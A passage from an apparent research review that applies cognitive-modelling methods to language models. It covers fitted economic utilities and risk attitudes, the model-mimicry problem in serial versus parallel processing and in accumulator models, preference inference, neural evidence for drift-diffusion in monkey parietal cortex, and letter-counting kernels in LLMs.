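Buchanan and Foster (July 2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested the assumptions behind a utility more directly. Twelve models chose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and standard deviation, and answered with a single token. All twelve favoured a portfolio with both a higher return and a lower risk. When a model preferred portfolio A to B and B to C, it also preferred A to C in 86% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

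Irrelevant features had much larger effects. In one test, options A and B were the same portfolio, so each should have received half the probability. Another tested independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) by adding a third portfolio with a lower return and a higher risk than both of the others. The score for both tests is

2 / (1 + exp(|D|))

where D is the log-odds between the identical portfolios in the first test and the change in log-odds in the second. A score of 1 means no effect, while 0.5 corresponds to log-odds of 1.1, or odds of three to one. The table shows six of the twelve models.

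| Model | Identical portfolios | IIA | Transitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.000 | 0.122 | 0.968 |
| GPT-4o | 0.009 | 0.301 | 1.000 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.000 | 0.503 | 1.000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.000 | 0.802 | 0.987 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.797 | 0.327 | 0.986 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.836 | 0.920 | 0.994 |

Buchanan and Foster call IIA the weakest axiom throughout, but all the models except Gemma 2 (11 of 12) scored lower on identical portfolios. They consider that failure harmless because either answer leads to the same portfolio. But the same order bias could decide a choice between two slightly different portfolios, so a user who lists them in only one order may get the worse one. For the other tests, they removed the bias by combining the log-odds from both orders.

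The IIA scores depend on how strongly a model's logits respond to anything, so they don't show which model has the most stable preferences. One extra percentage point of return raises the log-odds by about 1.5 in Gemma 4 and 0.04 in Llama 3.1 8B. The added portfolio typically shifted the log-odds by about 2.7 in Gemma 4 and 0.16 in Llama, which is roughly equivalent to 1.8 points of return for Gemma 4 and 4 for Llama. Llama has the best IIA score of the twelve models, but by this measure an irrelevant option distorts its preferences more than Gemma 4's. Sampling error also lowers the IIA scores of the OpenAI and Anthropic models, because their probabilities come from repeated answers instead of logits.

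The study also estimated each model's attitude to risk with the formula

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in percent. A positive β means risk aversion. All twelve models had one, ranging from about 0.003 to 0.011. Suppose one portfolio returns 6% with a standard deviation of 10% and another returns 10% with a standard deviation of 30%. A model at the low end would choose the riskier portfolio, and a model at the high end the safer one. Someone who delegates investments to a model without specifying an attitude to risk therefore gets whatever attitude that model happens to have.

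### Comparing models with people

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory has a value function and a weighting function. In a common version, a gain of x has the value x^α and a loss of the same size has the value −λx^α. An α below 1 means that each extra pound matters less than the one before, and a λ above 1 means that losses count for more than equal gains. The weighting function replaces probabilities with the weights people seem to give them. This function matters little for the next study, where every gamble was a 50–50 chance.

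Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models to rate how winning or losing between £0.20 and £12 would feel. When each amount had its own prompt, the exponents for nine chat models were between 0.01 and 0.37, compared with about 0.88 in people's choices. £10 counts 7.6 times as much as £1 with an exponent of 0.88, but only 1.6 times as much with an exponent of 0.2. Eight of the nine models also rated gains more intensely than losses overall, whereas people in the same task rate them about equally.

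The curve mostly disappeared when two of the models rated all the amounts in a single prompt. The exponent for gpt-5-nano rose from below 0.2 to 0.98, which makes the curve almost a straight line. In choices between a gamble and a sure amount, λ was between 0.88 and 1.59 across the nine models, compared with about 2 in people. The models' ratings did not reliably explain their choices better than the amounts of money did. A value function from such ratings therefore describes a model's answers to one question format and may be a poor guide to its choices.

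*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) used a theory of how context changes choices. In this theory, people first categorise a purchase as a treat or a practical necessity, and the category then determines how much they attend to its quality and price. Someone who sees jam as a treat, for example, should be more sensitive to its quality and less sensitive to its price.

The September 2026 study tested 12 models on standard and premium versions of 100 products. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to choose the premium version when the prompt suggested a treat. The effect was largest for products that aren't clearly treats or necessities, as the theory predicts. Larger models weren't reliably less sensitive to context, and letting a model reason first sometimes increased the effect.

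To test whether attention shifted as the theory says, Sun and colleagues varied prices and quality descriptions separately for ten of the models. Sensitivity to both shifted in the predicted direction in only 26% of the combinations of model and context, close to the 25% expected if the two directions were independent coin tosses. The models' choices changed much as people's do, but mostly without the changes in attention that the theory says cause this. No people answered the same questions, so the comparison with people relies on the theory and earlier human studies.

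A model's choices can change with context even if its preferences are stable. The prompts described a shopper who needed a product, so a model that picks the premium jam for someone buying a treat may just be inferring what that person wants. Sun and colleagues mention this possibility. The same ambiguity affects any experiment in which a model could be choosing for someone else.

### Dispositions or products of the question?

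Mazeika and colleagues take the fitted utilities as signs of real value systems that could come to guide behaviour. Rewording and translating the questions left GPT-4o's utilities largely unchanged, and the preferences that Slama and colleagues measured predicted some of the models' advice and refusals, so the answers can't be just an accident of one prompt. But a stable answer can still depend on the type of question, as the feeling ratings did. The incentive test is strong evidence that a high fitted utility doesn't automatically motivate a model to write better text.

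The evidence best fits an intermediate position, in which a fitted utility describes a tendency to choose in a certain way, and researchers have to test which other tasks it extends to. The exchange rates between lives are therefore a reason for concern if a model will allocate aid or advise people who do. They are much weaker evidence that the model would pursue those values on its own initiative.

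Training can also change these tendencies. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, which raised its agreement with the assembly on new questions from 73% to 91%. Buchanan and Foster trained the same model towards a β of 0.0045 and then measured 0.0046 on new portfolios. A utility measured before such training may therefore not describe the model afterwards. The original preferences may still have been real, since training could change a real disposition too.

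Training for another purpose can make a model's preferences less definite. In *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B on invented documents meant to instil habits such as self-promotion. They measured its decisiveness as the average of |2P − 1| over pairs of options, where P is the fitted probability of choosing the first. Decisiveness fell from 65% to 33%, roughly the same as picking the favoured option 67% of the time instead of 83%. It fell less when they trained the version of the model from before it became an assistant and added the resulting change in weights to the finished assistant.

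A stronger test would fit utilities in one task and use them, without refitting, to predict choices in a very different one. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a suitable design that compares preferences from fifteen choice tasks with those inferred from strategic games. The design allows for occasional random answers, so that a lapse doesn't count as a change of preference. If the same utilities predicted behaviour in both the tasks and the games, they would be less likely to be a product of the question format.

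## Can different internal processes produce the same behaviour?

Psychologists call it mimicry when two models describe different internal processes but predict the same behaviour. For example, Luce's rule, which gives each option a fixed value, predicts the same choice probabilities as a model in which each option's value varies with Gumbel noise and the option with the highest value is chosen. A good fit supports both models equally, so it can't justify treating either as a description of the actual process.

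### Serial and parallel processing

In 1966 Saul Sternberg had people memorise up to six digits and then say whether a test digit was among them. Each extra digit lengthened the average response time by about 40 ms. Sternberg concluded that people compare the test digit with the memorised ones one at a time (serial processing) rather than all at once (parallel processing).

The straight line does rule out the simplest parallel system, in which the comparisons don't slow each other down. Suppose an unfinished comparison has a probability dt of finishing in the next dt seconds, for small dt, however long it has been running. The average time to finish all n comparisons is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n seconds. That is 1 second for one digit, 1.5 for two and 1.83 for three. Each digit adds less time than the one before, so the predicted times form a curve instead of a straight line.

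But the comparisons may share a limited capacity. If n comparisons run at a total rate of 1 per second, and the rest speed up to maintain that rate whenever one finishes, the next finish always takes 1 second on average, and all n take an average of n seconds. This parallel system therefore also predicts a straight line when mean time is plotted against n. Townsend (1990) recounts in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing* that several researchers, including Townsend, found such models within a few years of Sternberg's experiment. Many psychologists nevertheless continued to treat straight lines as proof of serial processing.

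Two systems can also match in more than their averages. Take two tasks, A and B, that run in parallel at a rate of 1 per second each. While both are running, the chance that one of them finishes in the next dt is 2dt, so the first finish takes 0.5 seconds on average. The other task is no closer to finishing than it was at the start, so it needs a further 1 second on average. Now take a serial system that tosses a coin to decide which task to do first, works on that one at a rate of 2, and then does the other at a rate of 1. The probability density for A finishing at time t₁ and B at a later time t₂ is

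parallel: e^(−t₁) × e^(−t₂)

serial: ½ × 2e^(−2t₁) × e^(−(t₂ − t₁))

Both equal e^(−(t₁ + t₂)), and the same holds when B finishes first. An experimenter who recorded both finishing times on every trial still could not tell the systems apart, and most experiments record only the final answer.

The serial system looks contrived, because it works twice as fast on whichever task it does first. Some researchers have similarly defended serial accounts of straight lines as the simpler explanation. Townsend replies that simplicity is hard to measure, and that when researchers call such results serial by convention, they soon accept it as fact. A straight line mainly shows that capacity is limited. In *Experimental Discrimination of the World's Simplest and Most Antipodal Models*, Townsend, Yang and Burns (2011) list three properties that psychologists have often confused with the serial–parallel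 question: capacity, when the system stops, and whether its parts affect each other.

### Accumulators without restrictions

Response times constrain a model more than choices alone do, but an accumulator model can still fit both if its parameters may vary freely from trial to trial. Suppose someone answers "left" after exactly 0.5 seconds on 60% of trials and "right" after exactly 2 seconds on the rest. This pattern does not look like evidence accumulation, yet a linear ballistic accumulator can fit it perfectly with a boundary of 1 and a non-decision time of 0. The drift rates are 2 for "left" and 0 for "right" on 60% of trials, and 0 for "left" and 0.5 for "right" on the others.

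This trick works for any data. If an answer took t seconds, we can set the drift rate on that trial to 1/t, with a boundary of 1. The diffusion model also has moment-to-moment noise, but we can make its effect negligible by using a large enough boundary a and a drift rate of a/t. The standard deviation of the decision time is then roughly s × t^(3/2)/a, where s is the standard deviation of the noise per square root of a second.

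In *Unfalsifiability and Mutual Translatability of Major Modeling Schemes for Choice Reaction Time*, Jones and Dzhafarov (2014) proved that both kinds of model can exactly match any pattern of choices and response times if the variation between trials can take any form. They conclude that the models' predictions come from assumptions about the shape of that variation, such as a normal distribution of drift rates. Modellers usually treat these assumptions as technical details.

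Most assumptions of selective influence rule out no pattern of data. Difficulty can be required to affect only the drift rate, for example, and the model will still fit any data if each level of difficulty can have its own arbitrary distribution of drift rates. The exception is the assumption that instructions to be fast or accurate do not change the drift rate. In the example above, doubling the boundary would then double every response time without changing any answers, whereas people who take more care usually become more accurate. But Jones and Dzhafarov consider this assumption theoretically questionable, and the moving-dots experiments have given conflicting results about whether it holds.

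*The falsifiability of actual decision-making models* (2014), a published reply, calls the main result unsurprising because a model with infinitely flexible distributions could fit anything, which is why nobody had proposed one in more than half a century of work. The reply also rejects the conclusion that existing models owe their success to their assumptions about distributions. One reason to agree is that the main result depends on making moment-to-moment noise irrelevant. In the ordinary diffusion model, that noise causes errors even when the drift rate favours the right answer, and a higher boundary makes those errors rarer. This explains why caution improves accuracy, and an accumulator without the noise loses that explanation.

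The models researchers use in practice can fail, as the diffusion model did with response times in some of Hellmann and Pachur's data on gambles. The theorem matters more for how researchers respond to a failure, because they can usually repair a misfit by letting another parameter vary or by loosening the shape of a distribution, and each repair brings the model closer to one that could fit any data. A good fit also supports the accumulation process and the assumed distributions only in combination.

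### How much a good fit counts

In *How persuasive is a good fit* (2000), Roberts and Pashler argue more generally that a close fit is not in itself a reason to believe a theory with free parameters. A reader also needs to know which results the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule them out, and how likely those results were in the first place.

Suppose a theory fits a language model's score of 70% on some task. If the theory could have fitted any score from 50% to 100% with other parameter values, the fit is weak evidence for it. If the theory could have fitted only scores from 68% to 72%, but the score comes from ten trials, the fit is still weak evidence because the standard error is 14 percentage points. With 10,000 trials, the fit would be good evidence, unless every other sensible theory also predicts about 70%.

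By this standard, the finding that reasoning models write more tokens on harder problems is weak evidence for an accumulator, because few people expected the opposite result, even though an accumulator could hardly have fitted it. The moving-dots experiment by Palmer and colleagues provided much stronger evidence. The diffusion model predicted decision times almost exactly from the accuracy data, while a rival model's prediction was far off. The Bayesian information criterion is only a partial remedy, because it penalises a model for its number of parameters but does not account for how surprising the data would have been without the model.

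### Representation and process

In the 1970s psychologists disagreed about whether people store mental images as something like pictures or as lists of statements, such as "the cup is to the left of the plate". In *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, Anderson (1978) argued that behaviour could not settle the matter, because a theory of memory combines a representation with processes that act on it, and a change in the processes can compensate for a change in the representation.

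To see how, let f be a function that turns every picture into a list, and f⁻¹ the function that turns the list back into the picture. If the picture theory includes a process T, such as rotation, the list theory can replace it with

T′(list) = f(T(f⁻¹(list)))

This process turns the list into a picture, rotates the picture and turns the result back into a list. The two theories then go through corresponding states and give the same answers.

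Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that the theorem doesn't support Anderson's conclusion. Hayes-Roth objected, among other things, to the assumption that an invertible function connects the two theories. For example, a list that records only which objects are to the left of others omits the distances between them, so no function can recover the picture from it. A theory with such lists would predict that people can't judge the distances from memory. Hayes-Roth also denied that the list theory deserves equal credence just because it can account for data that the picture theory explains.

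If carrying takes time, the two cash registers, one decimal and one binary, will be slow on different sums. Adding 16 and 5 requires a carry in decimal but not in binary, while adding 15 and 12 requires carries only in binary. The binary register could imitate the decimal one by converting every number to decimal first, or by pausing wherever a decimal register would carry, but either method needs extra machinery that does nothing for the addition. Response times therefore can't prove that a register works in decimal, but they can make it much less plausible that it is a binary register imitating a decimal one.

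### What an agent wants and how it errs

Mimicry is more troublesome when researchers infer values from choices, because they also have to assume how the chooser turns values into choices. Someone who picks A 70% of the time may value A 1 unit more than B and have an inverse temperature, β, of 0.85. The same choices would follow if this person valued B 1 unit more than A and had a β of −0.85, meaning that they tended to pick the option they valued less. Modellers rule out the second explanation by requiring β to be positive, but they can't confirm that assumption from the choices alone.

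Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that any behaviour can come from many different combinations of preferences and biases. They divide an agent into a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the agent's biases and mistakes. Even if an observer knows what the agent would do in every situation, any reward function is consistent with its behaviour, because the planner could ignore the reward and produce that same behaviour.

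Suppose a machine tries to serve a person whose reward function it doesn't know. Whatever the machine does, its result falls short of the best possible result by some amount if the reward function is R. If the reward function is −R, it falls short by the distance between its result and the worst result under R. The two shortfalls add up to the whole gap between best and worst, so at least one of them is half the gap or more. If the machine can't rule out either R or −R, it can't rule out losing at least half the gap.

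When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it, and they show that very short programs generate some absurd explanations.

- The agent wants nothing and follows its behaviour like a fixed script.
- The agent gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever it does and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
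- The agent has the negative of that reward function and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Each of these absurd explanations takes little more code than a description of the behaviour itself. A reasonable account of a person's biases seems to take far more, because it would have to specify, for instance, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore expect a preference for simplicity to favour the absurd explanations.

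They have no proof of this last step, and it is the weakest part of the argument. A reasonable account could be long and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour, since the person's real wants and habits did generate it. The argument would also apply to physics, where one can always write a "law" that lists everything that happens, but few people would conclude that a preference for simplicity is useless for finding physical laws.

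The reversed explanation is harder to dismiss. Putting a minus sign on both the planner and the reward function adds only a few symbols to any account, so simplicity barely distinguishes what a person wants from its exact opposite. A follow-up post, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, contrasts this with physics, where two theories that make identical predictions are equally useful for prediction. But a machine that serves a person's wants would behave very differently from one that serves their opposites.

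People can still judge what others want, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", such as beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as a mistake. They hope a few such assumptions would be enough to infer the rest from data.

Wrong assumptions can lead to wrong inferences about preferences, however. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider it practically impossible for a simple model to capture how human preferences lead to behaviour. They derive exact conditions for how far an agent can depart from several standard models before the inferred rewards become wrong. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes attempts to reduce the problem by adding known biases to the model by hand or by learning the model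 of behaviour from data. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that learning the model also requires assumptions from outside the data.

The utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to language models also rest on assumptions that the models' answers alone don't dictate. When GPT-4o answered "A" whichever outcome came first, they sensibly treated the effect of position as noise and the effect of content as preference. Correcting for position by averaging the log-odds over the two orders also assumes that the effects of position and preference are additive.

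### Experiments that can separate the rivals

An experiment can often distinguish models that make the same predictions for one condition. To tell serial from parallel processing, the experimenter can slow task A, task B or both, and check whether the delay from slowing both equals the sum of the separate delays. In the table, each task takes 1 second on average, or 2 seconds when slowed, and the times are exponentially distributed, as before.

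| Arrangement | Neither slowed | One slowed | Both slowed | Both slowed, if delays added up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial, both tasks needed | 2.00 s | 3.00 s | 4.00 s | 4.00 s |
| Parallel, both tasks needed | 1.50 s | 2.33 s | 3.00 s | 3.17 s |
| Parallel, first finish is enough | 0.50 s | 0.67 s | 1.00 s | 0.83 s |

When a parallel system has to finish both tasks, slowing both adds less time than the sum of the delays from slowing each alone, because the delays partly overlap. When finishing either task is enough, slowing both adds more than that sum, because if only one task is slowed, the other can still finish quickly. Townsend reports proofs that these patterns hold for independent parallel processes in general, not just exponential ones.

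This design rules out the serial mimic only if we assume selective influence. If the experimenter slows A to a rate of ½, the first finish in the parallel system comes at a rate of 1.5 instead of 2. The serial system can still match this, but only if its first stage slows to 1.5 even on trials when it does B first. Slowing A would then also slow B, which would violate selective influence.

The design also needs a lot of data. With these exponential times, it would take about 2,000 trials in each of the four conditions for the difference between 3.00 and 3.17 seconds to reach two standard errors. Townsend warns that some of the many human studies that found additive delays may have had too little statistical power to detect anything else. Researchers can easily run enough trials on a language model, but the number of reasoning tokens is a poor substitute for time in this test. A model writes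 the tokens for both subproblems whether it switches between them or finishes one before starting the other, so the delays would add up in either case.

Another check uses a search task in which every item on the display is a target and finding any one is enough to answer "yes". A serial searcher needs to check only the first item, so the response time should be the same for one target as for four. Parallel comparisons that don't slow each other would take 1 second for one target, 0.5 for two and 0.25 for four. Faster answers with more targets therefore rule out the ordinary serial model, and Townsend judges that such experiments mostly support parallel processing. A constant response time would not rule out parallel comparisons that share a fixed capacity.

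A second measure can rule out models that match on the first. Townsend describes experiments on accuracy in which people saw several items either all at once or one after another. When five items appear together for 200 ms, a serial system has about 40 ms for each. When each item appears alone for 200 ms, it has five times as long per item and should be more accurate. A parallel system with unlimited capacity should be equally accurate in both conditions. Studies in 1969 and 1972 used this method and found support for parallel processing. Response times can also show that a model fits only accuracy, as the recurrent network's two-peaked response times did in the comparison with RTNet.

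Testing a model on a new condition without refitting it rules out models that only copied the old data. Suppose an observer's drift rate, noise and boundary are all 1, which makes the observer right 88.1% of the time. If instructions to be careful raise only the boundary, and accuracy rises to 95.3%, the diffusion model has no free parameters left and must predict that the mean decision time rises from 0.76 to 1.36 seconds. The accumulator whose drift rates were copied from the data would predict no change in accuracy. But new choices can never rule out the agent with reversed wants and a reversed planner, because it makes the same choices in every situation as an agent with neither reversed.

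Before running any of these experiments, researchers can simulate data from each rival model and check whether fitting identifies the model that generated the data, as Wilson and Collins did with their simulated slot-machine players. This shows whether the planned experiment could exclude a model, though the simulation alone doesn't exclude any. Evans and colleagues used this method and found that the effect of an early pulse of motion, which seemed to reveal whether evidence leaks away, followed the same pattern under both of their models. Palminteri, Wyart and Koechlin (2017) describe a related use of simulation, in which researchers reject a model if it can't generate the effect they observed.

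For any of these tests to support valid inferences, the task must closely match the model's assumptions, as Boag et al. (2025) stress in *An Expert Guide to Planning Experimental Tasks For Evidence Accumulation Modeling*. Selective influence is an especially risky assumption. In the blind test by Dutilh and colleagues, teams' conclusions about what accuracy instructions had changed depended partly on which model they used. Townsend recommends combining several methods because each relies on different assumptions, and researchers studying a neural network can also examine its internal processes directly. Even then, the answer may hold only for one kind of task. In experiments where people matched pairs of patterns, they seemed to process simple patterns in parallel and complex ones serially.

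## Do the fitted quantities correspond to anything inside the network?

A drift-diffusion model fitted to choices and response times always returns a drift rate and a boundary, even if nothing inside the system accumulates evidence. To show that a fitted quantity exists in a brain or a network, researchers have to find it there, and the finding should pass three tests.

- **Readout:** a probe can read the quantity from internal activity on each trial, not just on average.
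- **Intervention:** changing that activity moves the matching parameter of the behavioural model and no other.
- **Transfer:** the readout and the intervention still work on tasks that played no part in finding the activity.

Suppose researchers think that a pattern of activations in a network holds the running total of evidence. The fitted drift rate, noise and boundary are all 1, so the network is right 88% of the time. A probe for the total should predict the network's answer even among trials with the same stimulus, because a probe that only distinguishes easy trials from hard ones may be detecting the stimulus instead of the total. If the researchers add 0.5 to the total at the start of each trial, the network should be right 97% of the time when the addition favours the correct answer and 64% when it favours the wrong one. Refitting the model should then show a shifted starting point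 but the same drift rate and boundary. If the network also judges tones, the same pattern should hold the running total during that task.

### Ramping neurons in the parietal cortex

Neuroscientists have spent over twenty years looking in monkeys' brains for the drift-diffusion model's running total. The leading candidate is the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a part of the parietal cortex involved in planning eye movements. In the moving-dots task, the monkey reports the dots' direction by looking at one of two targets. *Neural correlates and neural computations in posterior parietal cortex during perceptual decision-making* describes how LIP neurons fire faster and faster before the monkey looks at the target they respond to. The firing rate rises more steeply when more dots move together, and it reaches about the same level just before the eyes move. A running total that rises to a boundary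 would do the same.

Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, tested whether monkeys need this activity. They recorded from LIP and from the middle temporal area (MT), which responds to the motion itself, and then silenced each area with a drug. The first row of the table shows how well a neuron's firing predicts the monkey's choice, measured as the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance.

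| | MT | LIP |
|---|---|---|
| How well a neuron predicts the choice | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Sessions with the area silenced | 6 | 21 |
| Change in sensitivity to motion | −68.5% | −3.7% (not significant) |

LIP activity predicted the monkeys' choices much better than MT activity did, but the monkeys judged motion almost as well when LIP was silenced. The data are compatible with a true loss of up to about 9% from silencing LIP, which is still far smaller than the loss from silencing MT. The drug used to silence LIP was clearly working, because the monkeys chose the target on the affected side less often when they could look at either target freely.

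Katz and colleagues also estimated an integration kernel, which measures how much each of the seven motion pulses in a trial influenced the choice. If LIP stored the total, silencing it might have made the monkeys rely more on the latest pulses, but they found no such shift in the kernel. LIP activity was therefore a good readout of the decision, but silencing it seemed not to change how the monkeys decided.

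*Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated* (Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues, 2022) found an effect by silencing about 1.5 times as much tissue and looking at the first trials separately. In the first 100 trials, all four monkeys chose the target on the affected side less often. In sessions that began with a clear bias, the monkeys were right on only about 60% of trials when that target was correct, and on 80% to 100% when the other one was. The bias had almost disappeared after 500 trials, though the neurons were still silent, and it weakened from session to session.

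We would expect a bias if LIP on one side of the brain mainly supports one of the two choices. Electrically stimulating LIP also biases choices towards the stimulated neurons' target, and changes response times as if the total had shifted. Katz and colleagues object that stimulation also activates connected areas. They looked for signs of compensation in their own data, within and across sessions, and found none. But if they silenced only some of the relevant neurons, the compensation may have been too quick for them to detect.

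The two studies suggest that LIP contributes to these decisions but that monkeys can soon manage without much of it. Jeurissen and colleagues conclude that a null result from silencing an area can't rule out a causal role. The same problem can arise in a neural network. A language model with fixed weights can't learn to compensate over hundreds of trials, but if several of its components carry the same information, deleting one may change nothing.

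### Ramps or steps?

Averaging could produce the ramp. Suppose a neuron jumps from 10 to 30 spikes per second at a random moment between 200 and 700 milliseconds after the dots appear. Its firing rate is a step on every trial, but the average over many trials rises in a straight line.

In *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015) fitted a ramping model and a stepping model to single trials from 40 LIP neurons. The stepping model did better for 31 of them. It also better described how the variability of firing changed over time, and the direction of a neuron's step predicted the monkey's choice better than its spike count did.

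In *Comment on “Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps”*, Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016) argued that the comparison was biased towards steps. In the ramping model, the ramp had to start at a fixed time, while in the stepping model the jump could happen at any time. By their estimates, the monkey accumulated evidence for only 70 to 310 milliseconds of a display lasting 500 to 1,000 milliseconds. If accumulation started at a different moment on each trial, a short ramp would look more like a step than like a long ramp with a fixed start. They also pointed to experiments in which a monkey saw a series of shapes, each worth a certain amount of evidence. LIP neurons changed their firing by a graded amount after each shape instead of jumping once.

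Latimer and colleagues replied in *Response to Comment on “single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex”* (2016) that they had claimed only that stepping was the better statistical description of most of the neurons. The dispute continued over details of the ramping model, including whether firing rates have a lower limit.

Newer probes can record from many neurons at once, so researchers can average over neurons within a single trial instead of over trials. This used to be hard in LIP because neurons that respond to the same target are scattered through the area, as *Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates* explains. In *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions*, Stine, Trautmann and colleagues (2023) recorded 54 to 203 LIP neurons per session and averaged the activity of the 9 to 34 that responded to the relevant target. On single trials, this average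 fluctuated as it rose, much like the total in the drift-diffusion model. In *Tracking the evolution of a single choice*, Talluri and Nienborg (2024) consider recordings of this kind further evidence for the model.

These recordings don't show whether individual neurons ramp or step. Latimer and colleagues had already noted that a population can ramp on a single trial if each of its neurons steps at a different moment. The best-supported claim is therefore that the total exists in the population's activity.

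### An intervention on the boundary

Stine and colleagues also tested where the boundary is. LIP sends signals to the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps trigger eye movements. Neurons there fired in bursts, usually just before the monkey answered, so the researchers suspected that a burst occurs when the total crosses the boundary. If so, silencing the superior colliculus on one side should raise the boundary for one of the two targets.

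A higher boundary for the left target, for example, should make the monkey choose left less often, take longer when it does, and respond more sensitively to the motion, because its decisions now rest on more evidence. All three effects occurred. Damage to the eye-movement system could explain the bias, but it would not be expected to improve sensitivity. It also accounts for too little of the delay, since choices of the affected target took 0.18 seconds longer, while simple eye movements to it took only 0.05 seconds longer.

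In the fitted model, the boundary for the affected target rose by 31.9%, compared with 6.6% after a saline injection. LIP neurons also reached a higher firing rate before the monkey answered, as expected if the accumulated evidence has to reach a higher boundary.

The intervention wasn't perfectly selective, because fitting the data also required a constant bias in the drift rate towards the other target. The fit allowed both boundaries and this bias to change but held the effect of motion strength on drift fixed, so it couldn't show whether the quality of the evidence had changed. The intervention is still a good example of what such experiments should achieve, because the researchers predicted an unusual combination of effects from the parameter they expected to change.

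### Counting letters

In *Counting on Thinking* (Xue, Wilson and Xiong, 2026), seven language models did a task that an accumulator solves exactly. Each model saw one letter per turn of a conversation and had to say which of two letters, such as E and H, appeared more often. A program filled in "WAIT" as the model's reply to every letter except the last. At the last letter, the model either answered directly or reasoned first, and the earlier conversation was the same in both cases.

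In the standard condition there were 40 letters, 22 of one kind and 18 of the other. Other conditions had 20 or 60 letters, a larger or smaller difference, or irrelevant letters mixed in. Each model saw 200 sequences per condition. A model could solve the task by keeping a running difference, adding 1 for each E and subtracting 1 for each H. Every letter would then have the same influence on the answer, wherever it appears.

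To measure the actual influence, Xue and colleagues fitted

y = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_T x_T + error

where T is the number of letters. Each x is +1 for one target letter, −1 for the other and 0 for an irrelevant letter, and y is the difference between the model's final scores for the two answers. The weights w are the integration kernel, and for perfect counting they should all be equal.

When the models answered directly, they gave the last letters a lot of weight, the first letter a little, and the middle of the sequence hardly any. Such uneven weighting makes counting less accurate. Someone who looked only at the last 10 of the 40 letters, and tossed a coin when they were tied, would be right 64% of the time.

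The models' direct answers were poor. Xue and colleagues scored them by the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct answer, so higher scores are worse, and a model that always assigns 50% scores 0.69. The average across models was worse than this in all but the two conditions with the largest relative differences between the two counts. A model can score this badly and still usually be right, because the score heavily penalises confident errors. For example, a model that always gives 90% to its preferred answer and is right 60% of the time scores 0.98. Longer sequences produced worse scores, even though the difference between the counts grew from 2 in 20 letters to 6 in 60.

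Reasoning improved the scores at every length and level of difficulty, and it made the kernels nearly uniform. In four of the models, the researchers also recorded attention weights, which show how much the network draws on each earlier token as it processes the current one. With or without reasoning, attention at the answer was concentrated on the first and last letters, so the nearly uniform kernels do not appear to come from the models drawing more evenly on the letters when they answered.

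The written reasoning suggests another explanation, that the models recount the letters before answering. In several trials that Xue and colleagues selected as examples, the models went back through the letters and wrote down counts, and part of the attention at the answer then went to those counts. Most other trials the researchers inspected looked similar, but they didn't measure how often this happens. The number of reasoning tokens also fits a recount, because it grew strongly with the number of letters and much less with the difficulty of the comparison. An accumulator with a boundary should be sensitive to difficulty.

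Xue and colleagues conclude that the models probably construct a count when they reason but not when they answer directly. However, the models might already hold a count after the last letter and need the reasoning only to use it. The researchers can't rule this out because they didn't probe the activations for a running difference. Such a count is at least possible, because in a 2025 study they cite, a deployed model kept a running count of characters to predict where lines would break.

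They also propose intervening on the written counts. If a model has written "E: 22, H: 18" and an experimenter swaps the numbers, the answer should change from E to H. Another test would compare the effect of supplying the correct counts with that of supplying uninformative text of the same length.

### Why a kernel is not an accumulator

A kernel that favours recent letters looks like the leaky accumulator of Usher and McClelland, in which old evidence fades. Xue and colleagues explain why they don't interpret it that way. If evidence enters an accumulator at time t with weight w(t) and then leaks away with a time constant τ, its influence on the total at the final time T is proportional to

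w(t) × exp(−(T − t)/τ)

The kernel measures only this product. Suppose a letter's influence halves for every ten letters that follow it. An accumulator could produce this pattern by weighting all letters equally on arrival and losing about 7% of its total at each step, or by losing nothing and giving later letters more weight on arrival. There may even be no accumulator, because all the letters are still in the conversation and the model can attend to them when it answers. Xue and colleagues therefore call the kernel a functional description of how evidence affects the answer, not an estimate of an internal accumulator.

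Letters near the end of the sequence had more weight in the kernels whether the sequence had 20, 40 or 60 letters, so a letter's weight can't depend only on its distance from the start. But the prompt stated the sequence length, so the models could have used it to give more weight to letters near the end. Hiding the length would make this less likely, and a probe after each letter could test directly whether the network keeps a running total and whether that total fades.

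The kernel can also change while the network's weights stay fixed. In another experiment, the models played ten games in one conversation, answering directly, and were told after each game whether they had been right. As the games went on, they became more confident but gave less probability to the correct answer, and the last letter gained even more influence.

### A Bayesian observer tested by changing the conditions

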